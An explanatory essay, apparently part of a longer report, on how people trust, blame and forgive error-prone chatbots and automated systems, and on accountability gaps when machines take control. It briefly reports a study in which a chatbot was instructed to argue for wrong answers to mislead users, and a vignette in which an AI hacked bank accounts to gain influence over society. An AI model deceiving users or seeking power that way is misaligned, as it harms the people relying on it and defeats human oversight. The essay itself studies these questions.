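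Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard. The design may also have limited how much the warnings could help. The researchers balanced the questions for right and wrong answers and for high and low uncertainty. If high uncertainty was as common on right answers as on wrong ones, nobody could have used it to tell them apart. The researchers chose not to select answers with especially good uncertainty estimates, because current models are often confident when wrong.

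Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty worked less well. Such phrases help users only if the model is more likely to be wrong when it uses them.

### How users explain an error

How a user explains an error affects what she should do next. If the chatbot only lacks information about physics, it may still be useful for cooking, but if someone has set it up to mislead her, it isn't safe to use for either.

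People seem bad at telling whether a chatbot is wrong by mistake or because it was instructed to be. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants whose chatbot had argued for four wrong answers knew that it was often wrong. On a seven-point scale, they gave 5.7 to the explanation that it had made errors or had incorrect information, and 5.9 to the explanation that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The second explanation was true, and the model could have answered correctly if asked to.

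Explanations also depend on the type of error. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot gets the time of her reservation wrong. In another, she says she likes problem solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. In the third, it cites an article that does not exist.

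About 12% of the comments on the wrong time blamed Alice's own input, and 11% said the chatbot had lacked information. For the career advice, 40% of comments called the error minor and 19% called it serious. Some people blamed the programming or the training data. Comments on the invented article focused more on future use. People wrote that AI has limits, that their trust would depend on how it did next, or that they no longer trusted it. Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong time than after either of the other errors. A wrong time zone has an obvious cause and is easy to fix, while a chatbot that invents one article could invent another.

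### What people will pay for a tool that errs

Some AI errors are surprising because the same system succeeds at harder tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether such errors put people off more than errors on tasks that are also hard for humans. The researchers showed each of 577 American adults, recruited with quotas for age, gender and race, ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants guessed before each attempt whether it would succeed, and afterwards saw a summary of the results.

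They then received eight new diagrams and bid on each for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the diagram correctly. The computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, the best bid is exactly what the chance is worth to the bidder. Someone who doesn't mind risk and expects the tool to succeed 90% of the time should bid 45 cents.

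| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid less after seeing more failures, as the researchers had predicted, so they did not trust a tool blindly once they had seen its record. Their bids were also low throughout, and the gap was largest for the best tool. They may have disliked the risk, or doubted their own part in the task, since they had to write the description themselves.

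The researchers had also predicted that failures on easy diagrams would lower bids more than failures on hard ones. The average bid was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be chance. Everyone could see every failure, easy or hard, which may explain why this result differs from the finding that blatant mistakes drive people away. The average bid could also stay the same even if participants responded sensibly. A participant who worked out that the tool failed only on simple diagrams should bid little for those and a lot for complex ones.

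Easy failures may still have affected some people. They lowered participants' expectations of AI's usefulness slightly more than hard failures did. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures also bid clearly less than those who saw five hard ones. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, so it needs repeating.

The tool drew one diagram at a time and everyone could see the result, so the experiment is weak evidence about AI agents, whose errors may go undiscovered for weeks. If feedback matters as much for agents as it did for the chatbots in Jones's experiments, users may keep trusting an agent until they discover its errors. An agent's mistake may also be more serious than a misdrawn arrow if, for example, it makes the user miss a flight.

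### When an AI corrects a human expert

Sometimes the person makes the error and the machine catches it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play a student planning courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice, then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Although everyone ended up with a valid schedule, the adviser's errors lowered people's trust in him and their willingness to use him again. There was no detectable increase in trust in the AI when it caught the errors.

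Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) published a medical version in September. They asked 166 people to imagine being the patient in a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot. The technician made two errors or none, and again corrected every error before the end. In the combined results of this study and the advising study, errors lowered all eight ratings people gave the expert, including expertise, integrity and goodwill.

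To study trust in the AI, Kim and colleagues looked at the 219 people from the two studies whose expert had AI support. Among them, the expert's errors lowered all three ratings of trust in the expert but did not detectably change trust in the AI, or in the expert and the AI as a team. They warn that they did not test whether the effect on trust in the expert was larger than the effect on trust in the AI. This matters because one of two similar effects can easily reach statistical significance while the other does not.

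The AI in these studies was also right every time, by design. It either caught a real error or correctly confirmed that there was none. Perhaps participants expected a checking system to catch errors and saw no reason to think better of it when it did.

How the AI became involved sometimes affected trust in the expert. In the medical study, people rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 out of 7 when the AI monitored the scan automatically, 4.99 when the technician asked it for help, and 4.61 when he used a reference book. Some participants saw asking the AI as a sign of uncertainty, though others thought it conscientious. In the advising study, expertise ratings hardly differed.

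### Apologies and corrections

Ashktorab and colleagues used the conversations with Alice to test which apologies people prefer. After each error, participants chose between two apologies at a time. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added the cause of the error, and an empathic one acknowledged the error's effect on the user. The chatbot then fixed the problem the same way whichever apology it had given.

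| Error | Cause given in the explanatory apology | Effect acknowledged in the empathic apology | Preferred apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | A time-zone difference | Confusion and inconvenience | Explanatory |
| Stereotyped career advice | Biases in the training data | Unfair limits on people's choices | Empathic |
| Invented article | Answers based on patterns, with no live checking | Frustration and wasted time | No clear preference |

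For the career advice, the explanation did no better than the rote apology, and some participants read it as an excuse. For the invented article, if the chatbot honestly explains that it cannot check its sources, Alice has little reason to trust the replacement it offers. Some participants favored the rote apology, most of whom liked that it was short.

These preferences were about someone else's conversation, and every conversation ended with a successful repair and a satisfied Alice. They don't show that any of the apologies would restore a real user's trust.

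*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) measured people's trust in a chatbot after its mistake was corrected. In the study, 120 people chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a webpage or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it had corrected itself, compared with 4.76 after the webpage and 4.79 after Dr. Kerry. They also rated Drew's expertise highest when it had corrected itself.

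Several participants saw the self-correction as a sign of honesty. Sen and Lee conclude that it fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility, which goes slightly beyond their data. Participants rated Drew only at the end, so the study shows that trust was higher after self-correction than after outside correction, but it can't show whether trust returned to its earlier level. The researchers had also scripted the correction, whereas a real chatbot must first detect its own error. A chatbot that occasionally corrects itself fluently could gain trust while leaving most of its errors uncorrected.

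Sen and Lee also cite research on robots in which none of the strategies of apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures. Robots that showed they had improved could end up more trusted than at the start. Repairing trust this way is difficult for chatbots, because users who cannot judge the answers cannot see that they have improved, just as they cannot see the errors.

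### Too much trust, then too little

The same person can trust a chatbot too much for months and then give it up after a single error. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a user without much knowledge of the subject notices only one error in 20. The chance that she notices an error in any given answer is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. After 100 answers, the chance that she has noticed none at all is

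0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

Suppose a user reads 100 answers from a chatbot, about ten of which are wrong, and notices no errors at first. She will probably think the chatbot is almost never wrong. Then she notices one error. If she realises that she catches only one error in 20, she should suspect that the 100 answers contain about 20 errors, twice the true number. She may therefore go from trusting the chatbot too much, because she counted only the errors she could see, to trusting it too little, because one visible error suggests many hidden ones.

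One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) seems not to have known that chatbots invent facts until the survey showed an example. "[N]ow every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure", the participant wrote. This is a sensible reaction to learning about a type of error one has never looked for. Someone who already expected occasional errors would learn much less from the same example.

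Many users do not lose trust so sharply. In the same study, 49% of participants said experience with invented facts had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Many trusted a chatbot for some purposes but not others. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, most people still came round to the chatbot's view after learning that it had been wrong four times in a row.

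The user in the example could avoid both mistakes by thoroughly checking a few answers while she still trusts the chatbot. If she looked up 20 of the 100 at random, she would probably find about two errors, which would give her a fair idea of how often the chatbot is wrong.

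## Are people forgiven for harms that machines are not?

Someone who knows how often a chatbot is wrong can decide, without blaming anyone, whether to keep using it. But when an error hurts a person, people usually also ask whose fault it was. The technology writer Om Malik wrote in April 2026 that we forgive human error "as if it were weather" but treat a machine's error as heresy. He was writing after three software accidents that were all explained as human error, including one in which Anthropic published 512,000 lines of its own code by mistake.

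Malik may be right that people tolerate human error more easily than a machine's, but tolerating an error is not the same as forgiving it. People tolerate rain, for example, without forgiving the weather. It is not obvious that anyone could forgive a machine.

### Resenting a person and managing a thing

Much of the philosophy on this subject starts from *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture about free will. In it, Strawson (1962) pointed out that when someone steps on a person's hand, it may hurt just as much if he was trying to help as if he acted out of contempt. The victim resents the contempt far more, because resentment is a reaction to the attitude behind an injury as well as to the pain.

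Some pleas, such as "he didn't realise" or "he was pushed", excuse an injury by showing that it did not express ill will. We can still see the man who caused it as an ordinary responsible adult. Other pleas, such as "he's only a child", suggest that he is not someone to resent at all. Strawson called the alternative the objective attitude, which means seeing someone as a person to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. He wrote that we can fight someone we see this way but not quarrel with him. The attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness.

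To ask for forgiveness, in his account, is partly to admit that one's attitude deserved resentment and partly to disown that attitude. To forgive is to accept this and give up the resentment. Strawson was not thinking of machines, but his account supports a short argument about them:

1. Forgiving someone means giving up resentment over something that was his fault.
2. It was his fault only if he could have understood what he was doing and done better.
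3. People do not treat present machines as able to understand and do better in this sense.
4. So people can tolerate a machine's error or refuse to tolerate it, but they can neither forgive it nor withhold forgiveness.

The third step is easy to doubt because it is a claim about how people behave, and people do get angry at machines such as printers. Strawson himself thought that the two attitudes can mix. He also noted that people can view a normal adult objectively for a while, to relieve the strain of involvement or to guide policy. For example, a hospital manager who hears that nurses keep confusing two bottles might move the bottles to separate shelves without asking which nurse was careless.

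### Can a machine deserve blame, or apologise?

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a program can be a moral agent without having a mind. They hold such a program accountable when it is the source of a harm, and suggest that people respond by repairing, disconnecting or deleting it. But they do not call it responsible, since that would require intentions. Most of the argument still holds, because repairing, disconnecting and deleting are all ways of managing a thing.

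Christian List's 2021 comparison of AI systems with corporations is a more serious challenge. People blame companies even though companies have no feelings of their own. If an AI system could judge right and wrong, had the information it needed and controlled its own actions, List sees no reason in principle why people should not hold it responsible too. If he is right, the third step is true of today's machines but may not be true of later ones. His argument does not show that any existing chatbot meets his conditions.

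A chatbot's apology looks empty on Strawson's account, since the chatbot may have had no attitude to disown. Users seem to have similar doubts about a chatbot's kindness. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), 27 computer science students had one session with a tutor they believed was human and one with a tutor they believed was an AI. The same human wrote the feedback in both. The students' questionnaire ratings of the two tutors were similar, with no statistically reliable differences, but in interviews they often doubted that the AI could really care about them. The tutors gave feedback and encouragement rather than apologies, but an apology depends even more on sincerity.

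An apology from a chatbot can still be useful. A user can learn from it that the error was not hers, which matters if she has been blaming her own instructions. The apology can also be the company's, delivered by a chatbot instead of a letter. The company can admit fault and promise to do better, and its engineers can keep the promise. The user may then forgive the company, but she has no reason to forgive the chatbot.

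### Intentions and outcomes

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest set of experiments on how people judge humans and machines. In these experiments, 5,904 Americans read short stories about harmful, offensive or unfair acts. Some read that a person had done the act, and others read that a machine had. Participants then rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the act was, among other things.

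| What happened | Who got the harsher judgement |
|---|---|
| A car hit a pedestrian who ran in front of it | The machine |
| An attempt to evacuate a whole town before a tsunami failed | The machine |
| A safer plan saved exactly half the town | Neither |
| A songwriter copied lyrics from lesser-known artists | The human, slightly |
| A cleaner wiped the bathroom floor with an old national flag | The human |
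| A recruiter discriminated against applicants from an ethnic minority | The human |

In the tsunami story, the full evacuation had a 50% chance of success, so both plans would save half the town on average. When the evacuation failed, participants preferred the politician who had chosen it to the algorithm that had made the same choice, and considered his choice more moral. They also preferred the politician when the evacuation succeeded, so leniency towards failure cannot fully explain his higher ratings. People also got more credit than machines for correcting earlier discrimination. This is what Strawson's account would suggest, since it treats gratitude and resentment as a pair.

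In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo reduces the results to one principle: "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." This principle could produce both halves of the table. In a toy model where harm and intention range from 0 to 1, the wrongness of a human act is harm × intention, and that of a machine's act is half the harm, whatever its intention. For a harm of 0.8, the machine always scores 0.40, while a person scores 0.08 for an accident (intention 0.1) and 0.72 for a deliberate act (intention 0.9). The machine therefore looks worse than the human in an accident, but better when the act seems deliberate.

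The data fit the principle only loosely. Hidalgo and his colleagues used more than 27,000 responses to predict how wrong people rated an act. For both humans and machines, ratings of harm alone explained over 40% of the variation, and ratings of intention alone explained at most 2%. Harm, intention and their product together explained 48% for humans and 43% for machines. So people judged both mainly by the harm, and intention made somewhat more difference for humans. The same participants rated harm, intention and wrongness, so some may have rated an act as more intentional because they disliked it.

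### When the person and the machine both fail

A car can now share the driving with a person, so an accident may involve two mistakes. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described fatal crashes in which one driver steered and another was supposed to step in if necessary. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, people blamed the second driver, and it made little difference whether that driver was a human or a machine.

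In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both were at fault. Here people blamed the human more in all five studies, but how much more varied widely between studies.

| Study | Participants | Material | Extra blame for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories | 17 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories | 17 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one person and killing five | 4 |
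| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 11 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Realistic newspaper articles, national sample | 3 |

The last study, which best represents the American public, found the smallest difference, three points out of 100. That difference is reliable, but it would probably not decide many cases.

People seem to blame a machine less when a human is also responsible for the car. In the second study, people gave a fully automated car or its maker an average of 76 points for failing to avoid the pedestrian, compared with 60 when a human was supposed to be monitoring the car and 49 when a human was driving and the machine was the backup. Participants in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* put most of the blame on the driver, although they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. That difficulty should have made the driver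 less at fault, according to the second step of the argument.

Some research finds that people judge machines more harshly than humans for similar harms. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes a study in which Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues compared reactions to a crash caused by a car's automated system with reactions to one caused by a human driver. People blamed the automated system and its manufacturer more than the driver. They also considered the automated crash more severe and thought the victim should receive more compensation, whether the crash injured or killed someone. The researchers suggest that automated crashes may arouse stronger negative feelings.

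Whether people judge humans or machines more harshly depends a good deal on who made a mistake. People were harder on the machine in Hidalgo's traffic accidents, where a pedestrian or dog ran into the road or a tree fell and neither driver had made an obvious mistake. When both had failed, Awad's participants were harder on the human. The results conflict when only one had failed. Liu's participants blamed automation more, but Awad's showed no reliable difference.

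Meier, Wylie and Laham (*Who's to Blame*, 2025) studied blame for people and machines that acted independently in driving, medicine and war. Their 628 participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. Blaming one also reduced the blame for the other. Perhaps the human drivers in Awad's study were blamed more because they shared control of one car with a machine, and people expect a human in a car to be responsible for it.

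"Blame" may also mean different things to different participants. Awad and his colleagues suggest that people who blame a car may want someone to punish the company, or may mean only that the car caused the death. People can blame a forest fire for driving them from their homes without thinking it deserves punishment. Participants blamed the car and its manufacturer to a similar degree, which perhaps supports the idea that they had the company in mind. In either case, high blame ratings would not show that people resent machines.

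### Different rules for robots

People may also disagree about what a machine ought to have done. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, Malle and Scheutz used a dilemma with a choice between killing one person to save four and doing nothing, which lets the four die. People blamed a human more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. The difference appeared when the robot was pictured as mechanical, but not when it looked human. Hidalgo and his colleagues repeated an earlier version of the experiment with 200 people and found only a slight difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

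People don't always seem to want robots to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports experiments, with 3,752 participants in all, in which a robot had to choose whom to rescue after an accident. Participants thought better of the robot for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident.

The effect of the robot's appearance suggests that people's judgements depend on the kind of mind they imagine the machine has. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) tested the roles of perceived agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel). People judged machines more like humans when they attributed more agency to them, but not when they attributed more experience. This is a problem for the view that only a creature with feelings can seem blameworthy. It fits the second step of the argument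 better, because understanding and doing better depend on agency.

### Chatbots that follow orders and agents that choose

AI agents make the question of agency more practical because they may choose how to carry out a task. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told about 160 participants of an AI that hacked bank accounts, varying how much the AI had decided for itself. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100.

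| What the AI decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the user told it to hack the accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The method, after the user asked it to make money | 74 | 50 |
| Both the goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

The AI received no more blame for choosing both the goal and the method than for choosing only the method. This is surprising, because in the last version the AI sought money to gain influence over society, and the user had not asked for money.

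Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When the AI gave the orders and a human did the hacking, people considered the human the greater cause, even if he had only followed instructions. They had not judged an obedient AI this way. People presumably think that a human can refuse an order, whereas they may see an obedient AI as the user's tool. In a further experiment, adding the AI's developer to the story made people see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause.

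Blaming an AI can have consequences for people. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. After explaining what counts as legal fault, they asked participants to divide the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

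When participants had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame often went to the user or even the victim instead of the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on how the researchers counted. A family deceived by the cloned voice could end up with more of the blame because a juror had first blamed a machine. Most participants never assigned any fault to the AI, even when they had the chance. This gives some support to the third step of the argument, although the question was about legal fault, and a person may resent something without thinking it legally at fault.

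### Do employers excuse AI more than workers?

Pavel, who writes the newsletter Product Picnic, has the opposite complaint to Malik's. He argues that people give language models "unearned grace", and that a colleague as unreliable would lose his job. Someone who was right 80% of the time but always claimed to be certain would soon lose everyone's trust. Pavel thinks users tolerate this from chatbots because chatbots talk like people, so users give them the patience they owe to their colleagues. He says managers who resent explaining a project to their own team will happily rewrite a prompt over and over.

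He offers no data, but many workers do say that they use AI output without checking it, and few managers would admit to accepting a new employee's work that way. Their tolerance need not come from kindness, however. Suppose an employee charges $20 for a report and makes a serious error in 2% of them, while a chatbot charges 10 cents and makes one in 10%. If each error costs $50 to put right, the average cost of a report is

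employee: $20 + 0.02 × $50 = $21.00

chatbot: $0.10 + 0.10 × $50 = $5.10.

The chatbot makes five times as many errors as the employee, but it still saves the firm money if an error costs less than about $249. Above that, the firm should keep the employee. If an error costs $1,000, for example, the employee's reports cost $40 each on average and the chatbot's cost about $100.

In Strawson's terms, a firm that reasons like this has taken the objective attitude to the chatbot. It tolerates the errors because they are cheap, and it has no resentment to give up. It may still treat its employees as responsible people and dismiss one of them for carelessness. That can be a double standard even though nobody has forgiven the machine. The double standard is worst when customers pay for the errors, because the 10 cents is then the only cost the firm sees.

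If Pavel is right, people should become less patient when the same model appears in a plain form with no conversation, whereas if tolerance depends mainly on price, the change should make little difference. Both explanations could be partly true, especially since the person who decides to buy a chatbot is often not the one who has to work with it.

### Are people really forgiven?

In these experiments, participants were most clearly lenient towards people in accidents such as the one where a pedestrian ran in front of the car. But a driver who could not have stopped has an excuse, so there is nothing to forgive. When people had clearly done wrong, by discriminating or by failing to prevent a crash, participants often judged them more harshly than machines, which is almost the reverse of the popular claim. People seem to give more weight to fault when they judge a human than when they judge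 a machine.

The participants were also judging strangers in stories, so being lenient had no consequences for them. Professionals who make real mistakes can face severe penalties. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, mistakenly gave a patient vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, instead of the sedative Versed. The patient died. Vaught admitted the error, but she lost her job and later her licence, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

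In James Reason's terms, Vaught made a slip when she took the wrong drug from the cabinet, and people can make slips in good faith. Prosecutors argued that she had also been negligent, because she had overridden a safeguard on the cabinet and missed several warnings. Her case became famous partly because such prosecutions are rare, so it is weak evidence of how nurses are usually treated. It does show that a person can be forgiven and still be punished. The patient's son told the court that his mother had been a forgiving person and would not have wanted Vaught to go to jail.

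The cabinet also contributed to the accident. Vaught typed the first two letters of "Versed", but the cabinet was searching by generic name. Versed's generic name is midazolam, so the search brought up vecuronium instead. Nobody could blame the cabinet for the death, though the hospital could change its settings. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital.

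## Who is answerable once a machine has control?

RaDonda Vaught took the wrong vial from the cabinet herself, so nobody doubted who had made the error, even though the cabinet's settings contributed to it. When a machine makes the choice, it is harder to say who should explain the outcome and bear its consequences. Machines can also take over a decision gradually. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites a scheme with ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything without human input. Four stages are enough to show how accountability changes.

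### One decision at four stages of handover

Suppose a laboratory has to decide whether a sample of lung tissue contains cancer.

| Who decides | Who knows what | Who can intervene | Who can fairly be asked to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pathologist | She has examined the sample and knows her reasons | She can look again or ask a colleague | The pathologist |
| A pathologist with machine advice | She has examined the sample, but may not know the basis for the advice | She can reject the advice | The pathologist for her decision, and the developer for the quality of the advice |
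| A machine under a pathologist's supervision | She sees the results and perhaps a few samples | She can stop a report if she notices an error in time | The pathologist for her checks, the hospital for the time it allowed her, and the developer for the machine |
| A machine alone | The staff know the result, and the developer knows how often such results are wrong | Probably nobody, until a later test or the patient's health contradicts the result | The clinic for using the machine, and the developer for its design and testing |

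The explanation a patient can get also changes. A pathologist working alone can say what she saw in the cells. Once the machine works alone, people can explain why they thought it was good enough to use, but perhaps not why it gave this patient this result.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias discusses a machine of this sort, intended to detect cancer in poor rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted more false alarms in return. A healthy person who gets a false alarm can reasonably ask them to defend that choice. Having an expert confirm every result would make accountability simpler, but the machine is meant for places without one.

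A machine may have more control in practice than it has officially. A pathologist who approves hundreds of reports an hour is formally a supervisor, but the machine is effectively deciding alone. A machine that is only meant to advise can also end up deciding if automation bias leads people to accept its advice uncritically.

### Why supervision weakens as machines improve

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people make poor supervisors of reliable machines. Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks they could not automate, which usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

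Even an experienced operator may lose the skills needed to take over after months of watching a machine, because those skills fade without practice. She also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an emergency leaves no time to do so. MITRE's *The Cult of AI* describes the same problem in partly automated cars, where a driver may suddenly get control back without knowing why. It also cites research showing that drivers overestimate how well they will respond to rare events.

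Watching a machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can help, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person monitoring it has what Bainbridge called an impossible task, because they cannot check each decision as it happens.

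Later research supports her, including studies that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Researchers and investigators have found complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system adequately, in simulated factories, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

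Some of this follows from arithmetic. If a machine makes one error in 1,000 cases, its supervisor sees 999 correct results for each wrong one. At 200 cases a day, she will meet about one error a week. Suppose she is good at her job, catching 90% of errors and wrongly objecting to only 1% of correct results. In 1,000 cases she will make about

999 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.90 ≈ 10.9 objections,

and about ten of them will be mistaken. Experience will teach her that when she and the machine disagree, she is usually wrong. Deferring to the machine then becomes a sensible habit, but it defeats the purpose of having her there.

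A better machine may therefore bring less improvement than its makers expect. The number of errors that get through equals the number the machine makes multiplied by the share the supervisor misses. The catch rates below are invented.

| Machine's errors in 10,000 cases | Share the supervisor catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 1 | None | 1 |

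If the machine becomes ten times as accurate but the share of errors its supervisor catches falls from 90% to 10%, the number of uncaught errors falls only from ten to nine. But a machine that makes one error in 10,000 cases does better without supervision than any of the others do with supervision. Automation may therefore still be justified when supervision is weak, but a supervisor should not be blamed as though she could have caught nearly every error.

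Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late. She thought the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the greatest investment in training, which may be unwelcome to companies that automate to save on staff.

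### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual way of assigning responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible if the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it does not. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In Turing's terms, the manufacturer is responsible for errors of functioning.

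Machines that keep learning fit this rule less well. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. She misses a meeting, and her company loses a lot of money. The lift isn't broken. It learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors. Its maker could not have predicted this one because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

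In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons that commit what would otherwise be war crimes. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* summarises the position as the view that perhaps no one can be held responsible when a self-driving car hits someone.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
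2. Some machines act in ways that neither their makers nor their users can predict or control.
3. So when such an act causes harm, it is unfair to hold the makers or users responsible.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible, because it cannot suffer punishment.
5. So nobody is responsible.

The argument assumes too quickly that if a maker cannot predict a particular act, it cannot predict the risk of such acts. The lift's maker could not know that this executive would miss this meeting, but it did know that a lift that learns by trial and error will sometimes keep people waiting. It could have added a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias concedes that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it may matter most to someone harmed by a product.

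### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that there is a responsibility gap and argues that AI makes too many people responsible. By responsibility he means answerability, an obligation to explain one's actions to the people they harmed. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong.

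His main example is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not at fault, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. They can ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented it. If the lorry drives itself, the same duty to answer can fall on the engineers who wrote the software, the people who tested it, the designers of its warnings and the person using it.

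The philosopher David Shoemaker rejects the example. He holds that the driver is not answerable, because the death does not reflect any judgement the driver made. Even if Kiener is right, he has closed only part of the gap. His driver can avoid blame by showing that he took care, and so could every engineer. The parents might then hear a dozen honest explanations and still find nobody at fault. Kiener recognises that dealing with so many answerable people is difficult in practice.

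Another reply is to decide in advance who pays. Under strict liability, someone must pay for a harm even if they were not careless. The victim gets compensation without having to find an engineer at fault, and the company has a reason to prevent errors. This doesn't refute the argument, since having to pay for a harm doesn't mean deserving blame for it. But it may be fair to ask a company that profits from a machine to pay for the damage even when it could not have foreseen the particular accident. Matthias later put more emphasis on corporate power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

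Another option is to accept some gaps. Matthias notes that when a remotely controlled Mars rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society shares the cost. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that some gaps are even welcome, because they spare people the burden of tragic choices. But the people who accept a gap are not always the ones who suffer from it. Losing a rover hurts nobody, but a healthy patient wrongly diagnosed with cancer has good reason to demand an answer.

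### The moral crumple zone

Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible for the harm a machine causes. Elish, an anthropologist, worries that the wrong person will be blamed. She uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Taking the blame protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

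One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. However, the control room had no direct display of an important water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the plant's filters.

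In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated aircraft and so, as Bainbridge would have expected, had little practice at flying by hand. Airbus knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

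Elish points out that official rules can create a crumple zone. Under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. So if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under those standards.

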